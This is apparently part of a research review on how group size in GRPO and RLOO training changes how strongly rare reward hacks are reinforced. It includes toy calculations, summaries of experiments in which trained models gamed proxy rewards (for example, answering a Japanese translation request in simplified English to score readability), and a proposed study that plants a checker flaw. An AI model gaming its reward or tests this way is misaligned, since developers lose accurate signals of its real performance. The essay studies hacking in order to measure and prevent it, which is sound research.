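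The ceiling limits the effect of extreme scores, but less tightly in large groups. Suppose the scores of honest answers have a standard deviation of 1, and one hack scores 10 points above their mean. RLOO gives the hack an advantage of about 10 at any G, while GRPO gives it about 1.5 at G = 4 and 6.2 at G = 64. If the hack scored 1,000 points above the mean, the GRPO figures would rise only to 1.5 and 7.9, while RLOO's would be about 1,000. But if 63 answers have equal scores and one scores slightly higher, GRPO also gives that one an advantage of about 7.9.

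### A hack that appears 1% of the time

We can compare group sizes by their push on the hack, which is the sum of the advantages of the hacks in a group, divided by the group size G. In a toy model where training can change only the log-odds of hacking, one update raises the log-odds by the push times the learning rate.

If a group of G answers contains k hacks and no other rewarded answers, the RLOO push is k(G − k)/(G(G − 1)). Its average is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a hack, so it doesn't depend on G. The GRPO push is √( (G − 1)·k·(G − k)/G³ ). The table gives its average over the possible values of k for a hack with p = 1% and a reward of 1, where all other answers have a reward of 0. The last row is for a rewarded behaviour that the model produces half the time.

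| | G = 4 | G = 16 | G = 64 | Limit for large G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a group contains a hack | 3.9% | 14.9% | 47.4% | 100% |
| GRPO advantage of a lone hack | 1.5 | 3.75 | 7.9 | none |
| Average GRPO push on the hack | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.066 | 0.0995 |
| Average RLOO push on the hack | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Standard deviation of the RLOO push | 0.049 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0 |
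| Average GRPO push, behaviour produced half the time | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

A group of 64 is 12 times as likely to contain a hack as a group of 4, and a lone hack's advantage is about five times as large, but that hack is only one answer in 64 instead of one in 4. Overall, the average push is 4.5 times as large. For a very rare hack, the push grows roughly as the square root of G until groups usually contain several hacks. As G grows further, the push approaches √(p(1 − p)), because RLOO's push of p(1 − p) is divided by the group's standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)) in a very large group.

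The push on the common behaviour grows by a factor of only 1.4 from G = 4 to G = 64. At G = 4, this push is 24 times the push on the rare hack, almost the same ratio as in RLOO (25). At G = 64, the ratio falls to 7. Larger groups therefore increase the relative weight GRPO gives to rare behaviour.

The hack's push also depends on how often the model earns the reward honestly. If honest answers earn the same reward half the time, a hack that appears in 1% of samples gets an average push of 0.0096 at G = 64, about a seventh of the figure in the table. GRPO therefore pushes rare hacks hardest on prompts that the model otherwise fails.

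### How a real training run can differ

These averages are for a model held fixed. As a hack becomes more common, more of the other answers in its group are also hacks, so its advantage shrinks. In the toy model, with a learning rate of 0.1 and every update equal to its average, the hack would go from 1% to 50% in about 1,080 updates with RLOO, 730 with GRPO at G = 4, and 230 with GRPO at G = 64. The run with G = 64 would still need about five times as many answers to the prompt as the run with G = 4, so whether a larger group makes the hack spread sooner can depend on whether one counts updates or answers.

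Most language-model training uses the AdamW optimizer, which divides each part of the update by its recent typical size. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that without a KL penalty, multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves AdamW's steps almost unchanged, unless gradients are so small that the optimizer's stability constant matters. If a larger G strengthened the push equally on every prompt, AdamW would mostly cancel the change, but it wouldn't cancel the shift from common to rare behaviour.

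AdamW can also make RLOO's average step depend on G, because it divides by the gradient's typical size, which noise increases. In the one-prompt example, dividing the average RLOO push by its root-mean-square size gives 0.20 at G = 4, 0.38 at G = 16 and 0.63 at G = 64. Averaging over many prompts weakens this effect, but only the average gradient is exactly independent of G.

Clipping matters when the software takes several steps on the same batch. Once a token's probability has risen by a set percentage, often 20%, a positive advantage stops contributing to the update, however large it is, so an advantage of 7.9 may change the model little more than one of 1.5. However, Fontana and colleagues show that AdamW's momentum can keep moving the weights after they reach the clipping boundary.

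In audit experiments by Li and colleagues, the sign of the push at the start of a run correctly predicted in 33 of 39 runs whether hacking would be suppressed, but its size did not reliably rank the methods.

### Rare correct answers

A rare correct answer benefits from larger groups, just as a rare hack does. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a correct answer would have a GRPO advantage of 9.95 if the mean and standard deviation were known exactly. A lone correct answer in a group of 8 gets only 2.5.

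*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* tests how often small groups make a problem look too easy. The researchers selected problems for which exactly one of eight answers was correct, then drew 128 answers to each. The success rate over those 128 answers was below one in eight for 24 of 50 problems from the MATH dataset and 15 of 50 from DAPO-Math-17k. On these problems, which were fewer than half of those selected, the group of eight gave the correct answer too little credit.

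A group can also miss a rare solution altogether while reinforcing more common ones. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this happens. Let μ be the probability of a correct answer and τ the probability of a correct answer of some rare kind. The chance that a group has mixed rewards but contains no answer of the rare kind is

(1 − τ)^G − (μ − τ)^G − (1 − μ)^G

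The first term is the chance that no answer is of the rare kind. The other two terms remove the groups in which all answers are correct or all are wrong, which produce no update. For example, suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time and uses an unusual method in a tenth of its correct answers, so μ = 20% and τ = 2%.

| G | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an update that misses the unusual method | 29% | 51% | 68% | 70% | 52% | 27% |

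Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually contain the unusual method, so the risk is highest in between, at G = 12 in this example. If the unusual 2% were hacks instead, the same figures would give the chance of reinforcing honest answers without reinforcing the hack.

This is consistent with the result for the average RLOO update, because when a rare answer does appear, its advantage makes up, on average, for the groups that miss it. But a run of misses can lower the answer's probability until the model hardly ever samples it again. Plyusov and colleagues simulated training on a choice among 128,000 actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct actions rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes most of that probability moved to a small subset of the correct actions.

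They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems with five group sizes. Pass@1 is the chance that one answer is correct, and pass@256 is the chance that at least one of 256 answers is correct. The last column shows the increase in negative log-likelihood for a fixed set of rare correct solutions. Larger values mean the solutions became less likely.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Loss of rare solutions |
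|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.9 | 70.5 | – |
| GRPO, G = 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| GRPO, G = 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| GRPO, G = 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| GRPO, G = 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |
| F-GRPO, G = 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 | 0.46 |

Pass@1 rose steadily with G, while pass@256 was lowest at G = 8. This fits the shape of the formula, but Plyusov and colleagues don't claim that the formula predicts where the low point will be. Their explanation for G = 2, that the model changes slowly because few groups produce an update, is only partly convincing, because pass@1 at G = 2 improved by 25 points, almost as much as at G = 8.

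The proposed method, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − k/G)^γ, where k is the number of correct answers and γ is usually 0.5. At G = 8, the multiplier is 0.94 for a group with one correct answer and 0.35 for a group with seven. Across three models and three GRPO-type algorithms, this raised pass@256 in mathematics by an average of 3.9 points without lowering pass@1. In the Qwen2.5-7B experiment, lowering the learning rate alone raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 69.2, so much of F-GRPO's gain there may come from smaller updates. F-GRPO could make reward hacking worse, because it keeps nearly full weight on groups with only one rewarded answer, where GRPO reinforces a rare hack most strongly. The experiments didn't test this.

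### How group size changes GRPO's objective

With rewards of 0 and 1, the average RLOO update follows the slope of the pass rate p, so on average RLOO works to raise the mean pass rate over all prompts. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that the same is true of GRPO without the standard deviation, apart from the factor (G − 1)/G. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies each prompt's slope by a weight that depends on both p and G:

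| Pass rate | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 16 | G = 64 | Limit for large G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 0.71 | 1.50 | 3.61 | 6.68 | 10.05 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.40 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2.00 |

At G = 2 and G = 3, the weight is the same for every pass rate, so GRPO has the same objective as RLOO. At G = 4, the weights differ by only 7%. As G grows, GRPO gives more priority to prompts that the model almost always fails or almost always passes.

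As the group size G grows, the weight approaches 1/√(p(1 − p)). *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that in this limit GRPO maximizes the average of arcsin(√p) instead of the average of p. Under this objective, raising a pass rate from 1% to 2% counts about as much as raising another from 50% to 54%, even if the passes in the 1% are hacks. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* shows that the weight falls short of its limit by a fraction of approximately 1/(8Gp(1 − p)), provided that groups usually contain several passes and several failures. The weight therefore approaches its limit slowly when the rewarded behaviour is rare. With p = 1%, it is at two-thirds of the limit at G = 64 and would need G of about 1,000 to reach 99%.

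#### Graded rewards

When rewards can take many values, G also changes which answers GRPO favours. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that at G = 2 only the order of the two rewards matters. The better answer gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, so GRPO favours answers that are likely to beat another answer from the current model. (The paper computes the standard deviation by dividing the squared deviations by G. PyTorch's default divides by G − 1, which gives advantages of ±0.71.) In very large groups, the advantage is the distance from the average reward in standard deviations, so the size of the reward difference matters too.

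Suppose a model writes in two styles equally often. Answers in the plain style always score 1. Answers in the other style usually score 0, but one in ten triggers a reward-model error and scores 20. The plain style wins 90% of comparisons between the two, so GRPO with G = 2 favours it. The other style has a higher average score of 2, so RLOO favours it at any G, as does GRPO with very large groups.

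#### With a KL penalty

Vojnovic and Yun also calculate where training would settle if GRPO has a KL penalty with coefficient β. Consider a question with two possible answers, of which the reference model gives the higher-scoring one, perhaps a hack, with probability π₀. At G = 2, GRPO settles at

π = ½ · ( 1 − β + √( (1 − β)² + 4βπ₀ ) )

With β = 0.5 and π₀ = 1%, this is 51%. In the limit of large groups, their formula gives 80%. Exponential tilting, the optimum for a reward of 0 or 1 with an ordinary KL penalty, gives only 7%.

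The difference arises partly because GRPO's penalty, in the form they analyse, acts like KL(reference ‖ model), which grows much less than KL(model ‖ reference) when a rare answer becomes common. Even if the reference model gave the hack once in a million times, GRPO with β = 0.5 would settle at giving it about 50% or 80% of the time, depending on G, provided that training sampled the hack in the first place. With β = 0.04, once Hugging Face's default, all three methods end above 95% when π₀ is 1%, so the penalty gives little protection.

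Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the penalty's strength relative to the reward. In large groups, this is equivalent to multiplying β by the standard deviation of the rewards. For a hack that appears 1% of the time and is the only rewarded answer, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the effective coefficient is about β/10. Including the penalty in the reward before normalization avoids this, because the division then applies to both.

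### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

The result that RLOO's average update doesn't depend on G assumes that each answer's reward depends on that answer alone. This assumption fails if, for example, a developer rewards an answer for the share of its group that it beats in pairwise comparisons, or adds a bonus for being different from the others.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what happens then. An answer affects its own reward and also the rewards of the others, which form its baseline. On average, both RLOO and GRPO without the standard deviation reinforce an answer according to

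(its own expected reward) − (the others' total expected reward) / (G − 1)

An answer therefore gains if it lowers the rewards of the other answers in its group. Maximizing the group's average reward would require adding the other answers' total reward instead of subtracting a share of it.

For win rates within the group, the total number of wins is fixed, so whatever one answer gains the others lose. The subtraction therefore counts part of the gain twice and multiplies the win-rate signal by G/(G − 1), which is 2 at G = 2, 1.33 at G = 4 and 1.14 at G = 8. This acts like a change in the learning rate if the win rate is the only reward, but it shifts the balance between rewards if the developer combines the win rate with a separate reward for correctness. Going from G = 8 to G = 2 gives the win rate 75% more weight relative to correctness. If the judge of the comparisons is easy to fool, it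 also gives more weight to fooling the judge.

A diversity bonus has the opposite problem. A bonus based on differences between pairs of answers keeps only (G − 2)/(2(G − 1)) of its intended weight, which is zero at G = 2, a third at G = 4 and three-sevenths at G = 8. At G = 2, both answers get the same bonus, so subtracting the group mean cancels it. Developers add such bonuses to stop a model from converging on one high-scoring answer, but with small groups the bonus may do little or nothing.

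Gao, Shi and colleagues tested this by training a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the distribution of people's answers to opinion surveys. The reward included a penalty for giving the same answer as others in the group. The squared error was 0.20 before training. GRPO with G = 2 raised it to 0.49, because the model gave nearly the same answer every time on 97% of test questions. With G = 4 and G = 8, the error was about 0.18, only slightly lower than before training.

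In a second test, on open-ended writing prompts, the reward combined quality with distance from the other answers. GRPO with G = 2 reduced the average number of distinct answers in ten samples from 4.3 to 2.7 and raised the quality score of a single answer from 7.6 to 9.0. Increasing the diversity bonus made the answers converge faster, because with this kind of reward the bonus multiplies the quality difference between two answers instead of favouring variety. A developer who tracked only the quality score would have missed the loss of variety.

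Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't solve the problem. A larger coefficient can, but only if G is above 2 and two answers always share the bonus equally. The coefficient then has to be multiplied by 2(G − 1)/(G − 2), which is 3 at G = 4 and 2.33 at G = 8.

Gao, Shi and colleagues propose a more general correction, Team-GRPO. For each answer i, it takes the group's total reward and subtracts G/(G − 1) times the total the other answers would have without answer i. For rewards based on pairwise distances, this needs no extra calls to a reward model. At G = 2, removing one answer leaves no pair to compare, so they replace the subtracted term with an estimate from the other answer and the rest of the batch. In the survey test, Team-GRPO reduced the error to about 0.08 at all three group sizes.

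## What experiments that vary group size show

In one translation experiment, larger groups raised one part of the reward and lowered another. In other experiments, the smallest groups changed the model most. None of these studies isolates the effect of the group size G, because changing G also changes the number of rollouts, the number of prompts, or both.

### A translation task in which larger groups favoured readability over accuracy

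In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward was the sum of two automatic scores: BLEURT, which estimates how accurate a translation is, and jReadability, which estimates how easy a Japanese text is to read. They varied G with Sarashina 2.2, a 3-billion-parameter Japanese model, and compared ordinary GRPO with a variant called MO-GRPO. Ordinary GRPO normalizes the sum of the two scores within each group, whereas MO-GRPO normalizes each score separately before adding them.

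| G | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: readability | GRPO: sum | MO-GRPO: accuracy | MO-GRPO: readability | MO-GRPO: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 1.44 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 1.48 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 1.44 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 1.51 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 1.48 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 1.45 |

(The last row comes from the paper's main experiment with the same model.)

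With ordinary GRPO, accuracy fell with each increase in G from 2 to 8, and at G = 4 and above it was lower than the untrained model's. With MO-GRPO, neither score depended much on G.

Ichihara and colleagues attribute the trade-off to how widely each score varies. If the two scores are uncorrelated, the correlation between one score and the GRPO advantage equals that score's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. For Sarashina's translations of social media posts, the standard deviations are 0.08 for accuracy and 0.21 for readability. If their ratio is the same within a group, the advantage correlates at 0.93 with readability and only 0.36 with accuracy. Under MO-GRPO, both correlations would be 0.71.

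This explains why GRPO favoured readability, but not why it did so more at larger G, because the ratio of the standard deviations doesn't depend on G. Larger groups may have given less noisy updates, or the runs with larger groups may have trained on more rollouts. Either explanation fits the sums in the table, because GRPO got better at maximizing the reward the researchers gave it from G = 2 to G = 6.

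Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on how much accuracy matters compared with readability. From G = 2 to G = 6, accuracy fell by about 0.4 standard deviations and readability rose by about 0.5. A developer who valued a standard deviation of each equally might prefer the model trained with G = 6.

Both scores are also training rewards, so neither is an independent measure of true reward. Ichihara and colleagues used a separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, in their main experiment at G = 8, but not for the runs with G = 2, 4 and 6. The judge preferred Sarashina's GRPO translations to those of the untrained model 66% of the time, even though the GRPO translations had a lower average accuracy score. It preferred the MO-GRPO translations to the untrained model's 77% of the time. The two scores evidently miss much of what the judge responds to, because when the researchers applied MO-GRPO to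 Qwen2.5-3B, another small model, neither score changed by more than 0.01, but the judge preferred the trained model 89% of the time.

Reward hacking is easier to see in the runs with Llama-3.2-3B. After GRPO training with G = 8, this model answered one request for a Japanese translation with a simplified English sentence. That sentence scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy, while MO-GRPO's Japanese translation scored 0.69 for accuracy. The judge preferred the GRPO model's outputs to the untrained model's only 36% of the time. In English-to-Chinese translation, the share of Llama's outputs that weren't in Chinese was 15% before training, 69% after GRPO and 6% after MO-GRPO. A large penalty for non-Chinese output cut the GRPO figure to 1%.

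The English answer also shows why an average accuracy score is hard to interpret. If a complete failure lowers the score by about 0.12 points, as in this example, an average drop of 0.03 could mean that a quarter of the translations failed completely or that all of them became slightly worse. Counting the outputs in the wrong language at each G would have distinguished these two cases.

The sweep covers one model, one language pair and a narrow range of G. Ichihara and colleagues don't report how many random seeds they used for the translation runs or what they held fixed as G changed. The trade-off also depends on the model. At G = 8, Qwen2.5-7B lost no accuracy under GRPO, and Llama-3-8B lost only 0.02.

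### RLOO and fine-tuning on the winners with two and four samples

Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO with RAFT, which fine-tunes a model on its top-scoring answers, using either two or four samples per prompt. They trained Pythia-6.9B to summarize Reddit posts, and trained both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues. For about 1,000 test prompts, GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those in the datasets. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer.

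| Method | Samples per prompt | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 61.3% |
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 61.9% |
| RAFT | 2 | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% | 56.1% |
| RAFT | 4 | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% | 59.5% |

Doubling the number of samples raised RAFT's average win rate by 3.4 points and RLOO's by 0.6. Theory predicts a larger effect in RAFT, because the number of samples determines how strictly RAFT selects but doesn't change the average RLOO update. Llama's answers also lengthened more under RAFT, from an average of 53 tokens to 62, than under RLOO, from 59 to 61. The evidence is weak, because the two gains in win rate differ by only about 1.5 standard errors, and including variation between training runs would make the standard error larger.

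Only RLOO's result for Pythia on dialogue looks like overoptimization. Ahmadian and colleagues report that win rates generally agreed with the reward model's scores except in this case, where the win rate was 3.9 points lower with four samples than with two. This difference is somewhat less than two standard errors. They also chose each model's checkpoint by its score from the training reward model, which would favour an overoptimized checkpoint if there was one. They didn't study overoptimization, and testing for it would require measuring true reward at several checkpoints for each group size.

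#### Noisy rewards and strong KL penalties

Ahmadian and colleagues also added random noise to the reward, with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5. At 3 and 5, the models' reward, measured without the noise, dropped far more for RAFT than for RLOO.

The difference follows from how the two methods use a score. RAFT trains on whichever answer ranks first, and noise often puts the wrong answer there. If the noise has three times the standard deviation of the real differences between answers, and both are normally distributed, the winner's real advantage is only about a third of what it would be without noise. In RLOO, an answer's advantage is a difference between rewards, so the noise cancels on average. The noise makes each update less precise but doesn't change its expected direction.

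This tests robustness to random errors. A reward model that consistently gives high scores to a hack makes a systematic error, which doesn't average out in RLOO either.

In the KL test, RLOO and RAFT both used two samples per prompt. Before comparing answers, they subtracted a penalty for distance from the reference model, weighted by β, from each answer's reward. With β at 0.1, they ended at the same KL divergence, but RLOO had the higher reward. With β at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, RAFT had a lower reward than RLOO and moved further from the reference model. Ahmadian and colleagues say RAFT is sensitive to β because the penalty can keep the reward model's preferred answer from ranking first.

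RAFT probably also drifts more because it trains on the better answer at full strength, even when the two rewards are almost equal. With two samples, RLOO multiplies its update by half the difference between the rewards, so almost equal rewards cause almost no change. A developer who raises the KL penalty to limit reward hacking may therefore get less protection in RAFT than in RLOO.

### Experiments in which small groups changed the model most

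In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the Countdown game, in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With GRPO, accuracy was higher at G = 4 than at G = 2, but only marginally higher at G = 8 than at G = 4. The KL divergence from the reference model was larger for smaller groups.

Drift was strongest with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty in its standard form. With G = 2 and no penalty, the model moved far from its starting point, its answers became noticeably shorter, and it performed poorly. Answers were longer with larger groups, or with a KL penalty at G = 2.

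Lian links short answers to reward hacking. In the GRPO runs with a weak KL penalty, the model gave short answers, some with no reasoning, that still earned a reward. Lian attributes this to GRPO averaging the loss within each answer before averaging over answers, which favours short answers. But DAPO averages over all the tokens in a group, and its answers also became shorter at G = 2 without a penalty, so GRPO's averaging can't be the whole explanation. A short answer is a hack only if the developer wanted the reasoning. When answers become short and accuracy is low, the model may simply have deteriorated.

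Lian's results and the translation results are compatible if small groups mainly add noise. Because AdamW rescales each update, a noisy gradient still produces a step of roughly normal length. More of that step is random when the group is small, so the KL divergence grows without much gain in reward. Larger groups direct more of the step toward raising the reward, including any part of the reward that the model can exploit. In both experiments, larger groups mostly reached a higher proxy reward, although in Lian's runs they also had a lower KL divergence. A developer who measured optimization pressure by KL divergence alone would conclude that small groups optimize harder.

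#### Training on random rewards

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested a reward that could not be exploited because a simulated coin flip set it to 0 or 1 for each answer. They trained three checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, on synthetic arithmetic problems for 500 updates per run, with one prompt per update. They ran five random seeds for each checkpoint at G = 4 and at G = 8, and counted the runs in which accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points.

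| Checkpoint | Large gains, G = 4 | Average change, G = 4 | Large gains, G = 8 | Average change, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of main pretraining | 1 of 5 | +7.5 points | 0 of 5 | +0.8 points |
| Early in the next training stage | 2 of 5 | +8.9 points | 0 of 5 | −4.0 points |
| End of that stage | 2 of 5 | +13.8 points | 0 of 5 | −6.1 points |

Some runs at G = 4 showed large changes. One rose from 16% to 85.5%, while another from the same checkpoint fell from 17.5% to 0.5%. The reward carried no information about which answers were correct, so random updates must have made the model better or worse at using abilities it already had.

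Mao and colleagues caution against reading this as a general effect of group size. The same five seeds were used at all three checkpoints, so the fifteen pairs of runs aren't independent, and a test that accounts for this gives a p-value of 0.125 for the difference in how often large gains occurred. In their earlier sweep of 1,224 runs, large gains occurred in 11.4% of runs at G = 4 and 10.9% at G = 8.

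Their later runs give another reason for doubt. With the last checkpoint, G = 4 and nearly the same procedure, only 3 of 32 runs had a large gain. At that rate, five runs would include no large gain 61% of the time, so seeing none at G = 8 isn't surprising.

Mao and colleagues also calculate how much noise random rewards add. Before the optimizer acts, the update averages zero, and its variance is proportional to (1 − 2^(1−G))/G. The variance is 1.76 times as large at G = 4 as at G = 8, but only 1.14 times as large at G = 2 as at G = 4, because at G = 2 half of all pairs receive equal rewards and produce no update. AdamW largely cancels a uniform change in gradient size, so the higher variance alone is not a reason to expect larger changes in the model at smaller G.

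The study doesn't measure reward hacking, but it shows that accuracy can change by tens of points even when the reward is random. Researchers who measure reward hacking with only one run per group size could easily mistake such a change for an effect of G.

### Sweeps that measure only accuracy

Many studies of group size train on mathematics or similar problems and report only how often the final answer is correct. Lian's Countdown sweep is an example. In the F-GRPO experiment with five group sizes, the accuracy of a single answer also rose steadily with G. But good accuracy doesn't always require larger groups. Lian cites a result by Wu and colleagues that GRPO with G = 2 can train stably if each batch contains more prompts, which make up for the noisier comparison within each group.

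These sweeps can help a developer find an efficient G, but they can't show reward hacking, because they don't measure a true reward separate from the proxy. If the same program checks the final answer in training and in testing, a model that has learned to exploit errors in the program gets a high score in both. A fall in test accuracy isn't evidence of hacking either, since unstable training or overfitting could cause it.

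In Lian's comparison of learning curves for DAPO, dynamic sampling, which replaces groups whose answers all have the same reward, raised the objective that the algorithm maximizes but didn't raise accuracy. A developer who tracked only the training objective would have judged it an improvement, so it helps to track a second measure such as accuracy.

### What else changes when G changes

Suppose a developer compares G = 4 with G = 64. The table shows three reasonable ways to set up the comparison.

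| Held fixed | G | Prompts per update | Rollouts per update | Updates | Total rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per update, number of updates | 4 | 128 | 512 | 256 | 131,072 |
| | 64 | 8 | 512 | 256 | 131,072 |
| Prompts per update, number of updates | 4 | 32 | 128 | 256 | 32,768 |
| | 64 | 32 | 2,048 | 256 | 524,288 |
| Rollouts per update, one pass over 8,192 prompts | 4 | 128 | 512 | 64 | 32,768 |
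| | 64 | 8 | 512 | 1,024 | 524,288 |

Under the third arrangement, the model trained with G = 64 gets sixteen times as many updates. If it hacks more, longer training may be the reason. Ahmadian and colleagues used the second arrangement, so they drew twice as many answers in runs with four samples as in runs with two. Mao and colleagues also kept the number of prompts and updates fixed. Ichihara and colleagues list three passes over the training data among their settings. If they used that setting in the sweep, the runs with G = 6 had three times as many rollouts as those with G = 2, and possibly three times as many updates.

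#### Rollouts and the discovery of a hack

A larger group is more likely to contain a rare hack. But if the hack works on every prompt, the chance of finding it in an update depends on the total number of rollouts. If the hack appears in 1% of answers, an update with 512 rollouts contains about five examples on average, whether the rollouts are split into 128 groups of 4 or 8 groups of 64. If an experiment instead fixes the number of prompts at 32 per update, the average rises from 1.3 examples at G = 4 to 20 at G = 64. The extra rollouts cause this increase, but the experiment would make it look like an effect of group size.

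#### Prompts per update

In the first arrangement, the model with G = 4 is trained on sixteen times as many prompts as the one with G = 64. This could matter for a hack that works only on certain kinds of prompt, because the run with G = 64 may rarely include them.

#### Learning rate

Larger groups give less noisy updates, so developers often raise the learning rate when they use them. A higher rate can make the model reach the same proxy reward in fewer updates, so if hacking appears sooner, developers can't tell whether the larger group or the higher rate caused it. Keeping the rate fixed doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a rate that suits G = 64 may be too high for G = 4.

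#### Normalization and the KL penalty

Turning off GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes both how strongly GRPO reinforces rare hacks and how strong a separate KL penalty is relative to the reward. For example, if rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.2, turning off the division makes the penalty five times as strong relative to the reward.

This may partly explain the results Ichihara and colleagues got when they removed the division at G = 8. Their readability score for Japanese has a standard deviation of about 0.2 across sentences. Removing the division lowered Sarashina's final readability from 0.86 to 0.73 and raised its accuracy from 0.62 to 0.67. The readability score for Chinese has a standard deviation of about 1 or more, so the division changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty much less. For Chinese, Llama produced non-Chinese text 71% of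 the time without the division and 69% with it. Qwen doesn't fit the pattern as well, since its Chinese readability changed less without the division. Still, a test of normalization should leave out the KL penalty or include it in the reward before normalizing.

#### Discarding groups with identical rewards

Dynamic sampling requires extra rollouts to replace groups whose rewards are all the same. *Prism-GRPO* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of reinforcement learning for robots, calculates the average number of rollouts needed to get one group with mixed rewards. This number is G divided by the probability that a group's rewards differ. At a 10% success rate, it is 11.6 rollouts for G = 4 and 14.0 for G = 8. In Lian's runs, dynamic sampling added over 25% to the time per training step.

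Dynamic sampling can also reverse the predicted effect of group size. Suppose that a hack appears in 1% of answers to every prompt and is the only way to earn a reward. Without dynamic sampling, most small groups contain no hack and contribute nothing to the update. With dynamic sampling, every remaining group contains at least one hack, and a single hack makes up a quarter of a group of 4 but only a sixty-fourth of a group of 64. As G rises from 4 to 64, the average push on the hack in the remaining groups falls from 0.38 to 0.14 with GRPO and from 0.25 to 0.02 with RLOO. AdamW would reduce these differences, as would prompts that the model can solve honestly. But two developers who compare G = 4 with G = 64 could still get opposite results if only one of them discards groups with identical rewards.

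### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment needs a proxy with known errors and a true reward that doesn't depend on the proxy. It should include one hack that the model has to discover and one change that can build up gradually, because group size may affect the two differently.

1. For the discrete hack, train a small open model on mathematics problems with a flawed checker that accepts any answer containing a certain phrase. Fine-tune the model beforehand so that it writes the phrase in about 1% of its answers. The true reward comes from the same checker without the flaw. Use some problems that the model solves about half the time and some that it almost never solves, since GRPO should reinforce the hack much more strongly on the second kind.
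2. For the gradual change, train the model to summarize posts. Use a large reward model's score as the true reward, and add a small bonus for length to get the proxy reward. Every answer has a length, so the model doesn't have to discover anything rare.
3. Compare G = 4, 16 and 64 under two matching rules. One fixes 512 rollouts per update, and the other fixes 32 prompts per update. The two rules coincide at G = 16, so there are five combinations to run. Keep the number of updates the same in all of them.
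4. Run each combination with and without division by the standard deviation. Use no KL penalty and no dynamic sampling, and take one optimizer step per batch so that clipping has little effect.
5. Use the same learning rate throughout, then repeat the runs with G = 4 and G = 64 at half and at twice that rate.
6. Use at least eight random seeds, and the same ones in every condition. With five pairs of runs, the exact test that Mao and colleagues use can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.06, even if all five differences point the same way. With eight pairs, it can reach 0.008.
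7. Repeat the smallest and largest group sizes with random rewards, to see how much the model changes without any useful signal.
8. Every 25 updates, sample about 5,000 answers to test prompts and record proxy reward, true reward, average length and the share of answers that contain the hack. With this many answers, a hack rate of 1% has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points.

Five combinations, two normalization settings, two tasks and eight seeds make 160 training runs, not counting the learning-rate repeats and the random-reward runs. Using the smallest models that can do the tasks would keep the amount of compute manageable.

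Regular measurement is essential because a model can improve and then get worse during training. In another test by Mao and colleagues, with G = 8, some runs received correct rewards for 50 updates and random ones after that. One had 78.5% accuracy at update 100 and 1% at update 500. Comparing only final checkpoints would have hidden the improvement, and could also hide a period of high true reward before hacking began.

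The researchers should plot the hack rate and true reward against the number of updates, the total number of rollouts and the proxy reward. The results would help to choose between several explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The hack spreads in fewer updates at G = 64 under both matching rules, but only with normalization | division by the standard deviation favours rare rewarded answers |
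| The hack spreads in fewer updates at G = 64 only when larger groups bring more rollouts | more examples of the hack and less noise in each update |
| Length changes as much with random rewards as with real ones | random drift |
| The curves differ by number of updates but coincide at equal proxy reward | G changes how fast training goes, with little effect on true reward at a given proxy reward |
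| Changing the learning rate at G = 4 reproduces the results at G = 64 | G acts mainly through the effective speed of training |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. For instance, normalization might determine how soon the discrete hack spreads, while the number of updates determines how long the summaries become. When the hack starts at 1% of answers, an update with 512 rollouts almost certainly contains an example, so the first rule mostly tests how strongly training reinforces a hack that has already appeared. To test discovery, the researchers would need to repeat some runs with a hack that starts at about 1 in 10,000 answers, which would appear in only about one in twenty updates of that size.

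## Checking for reward hacking during group-based training

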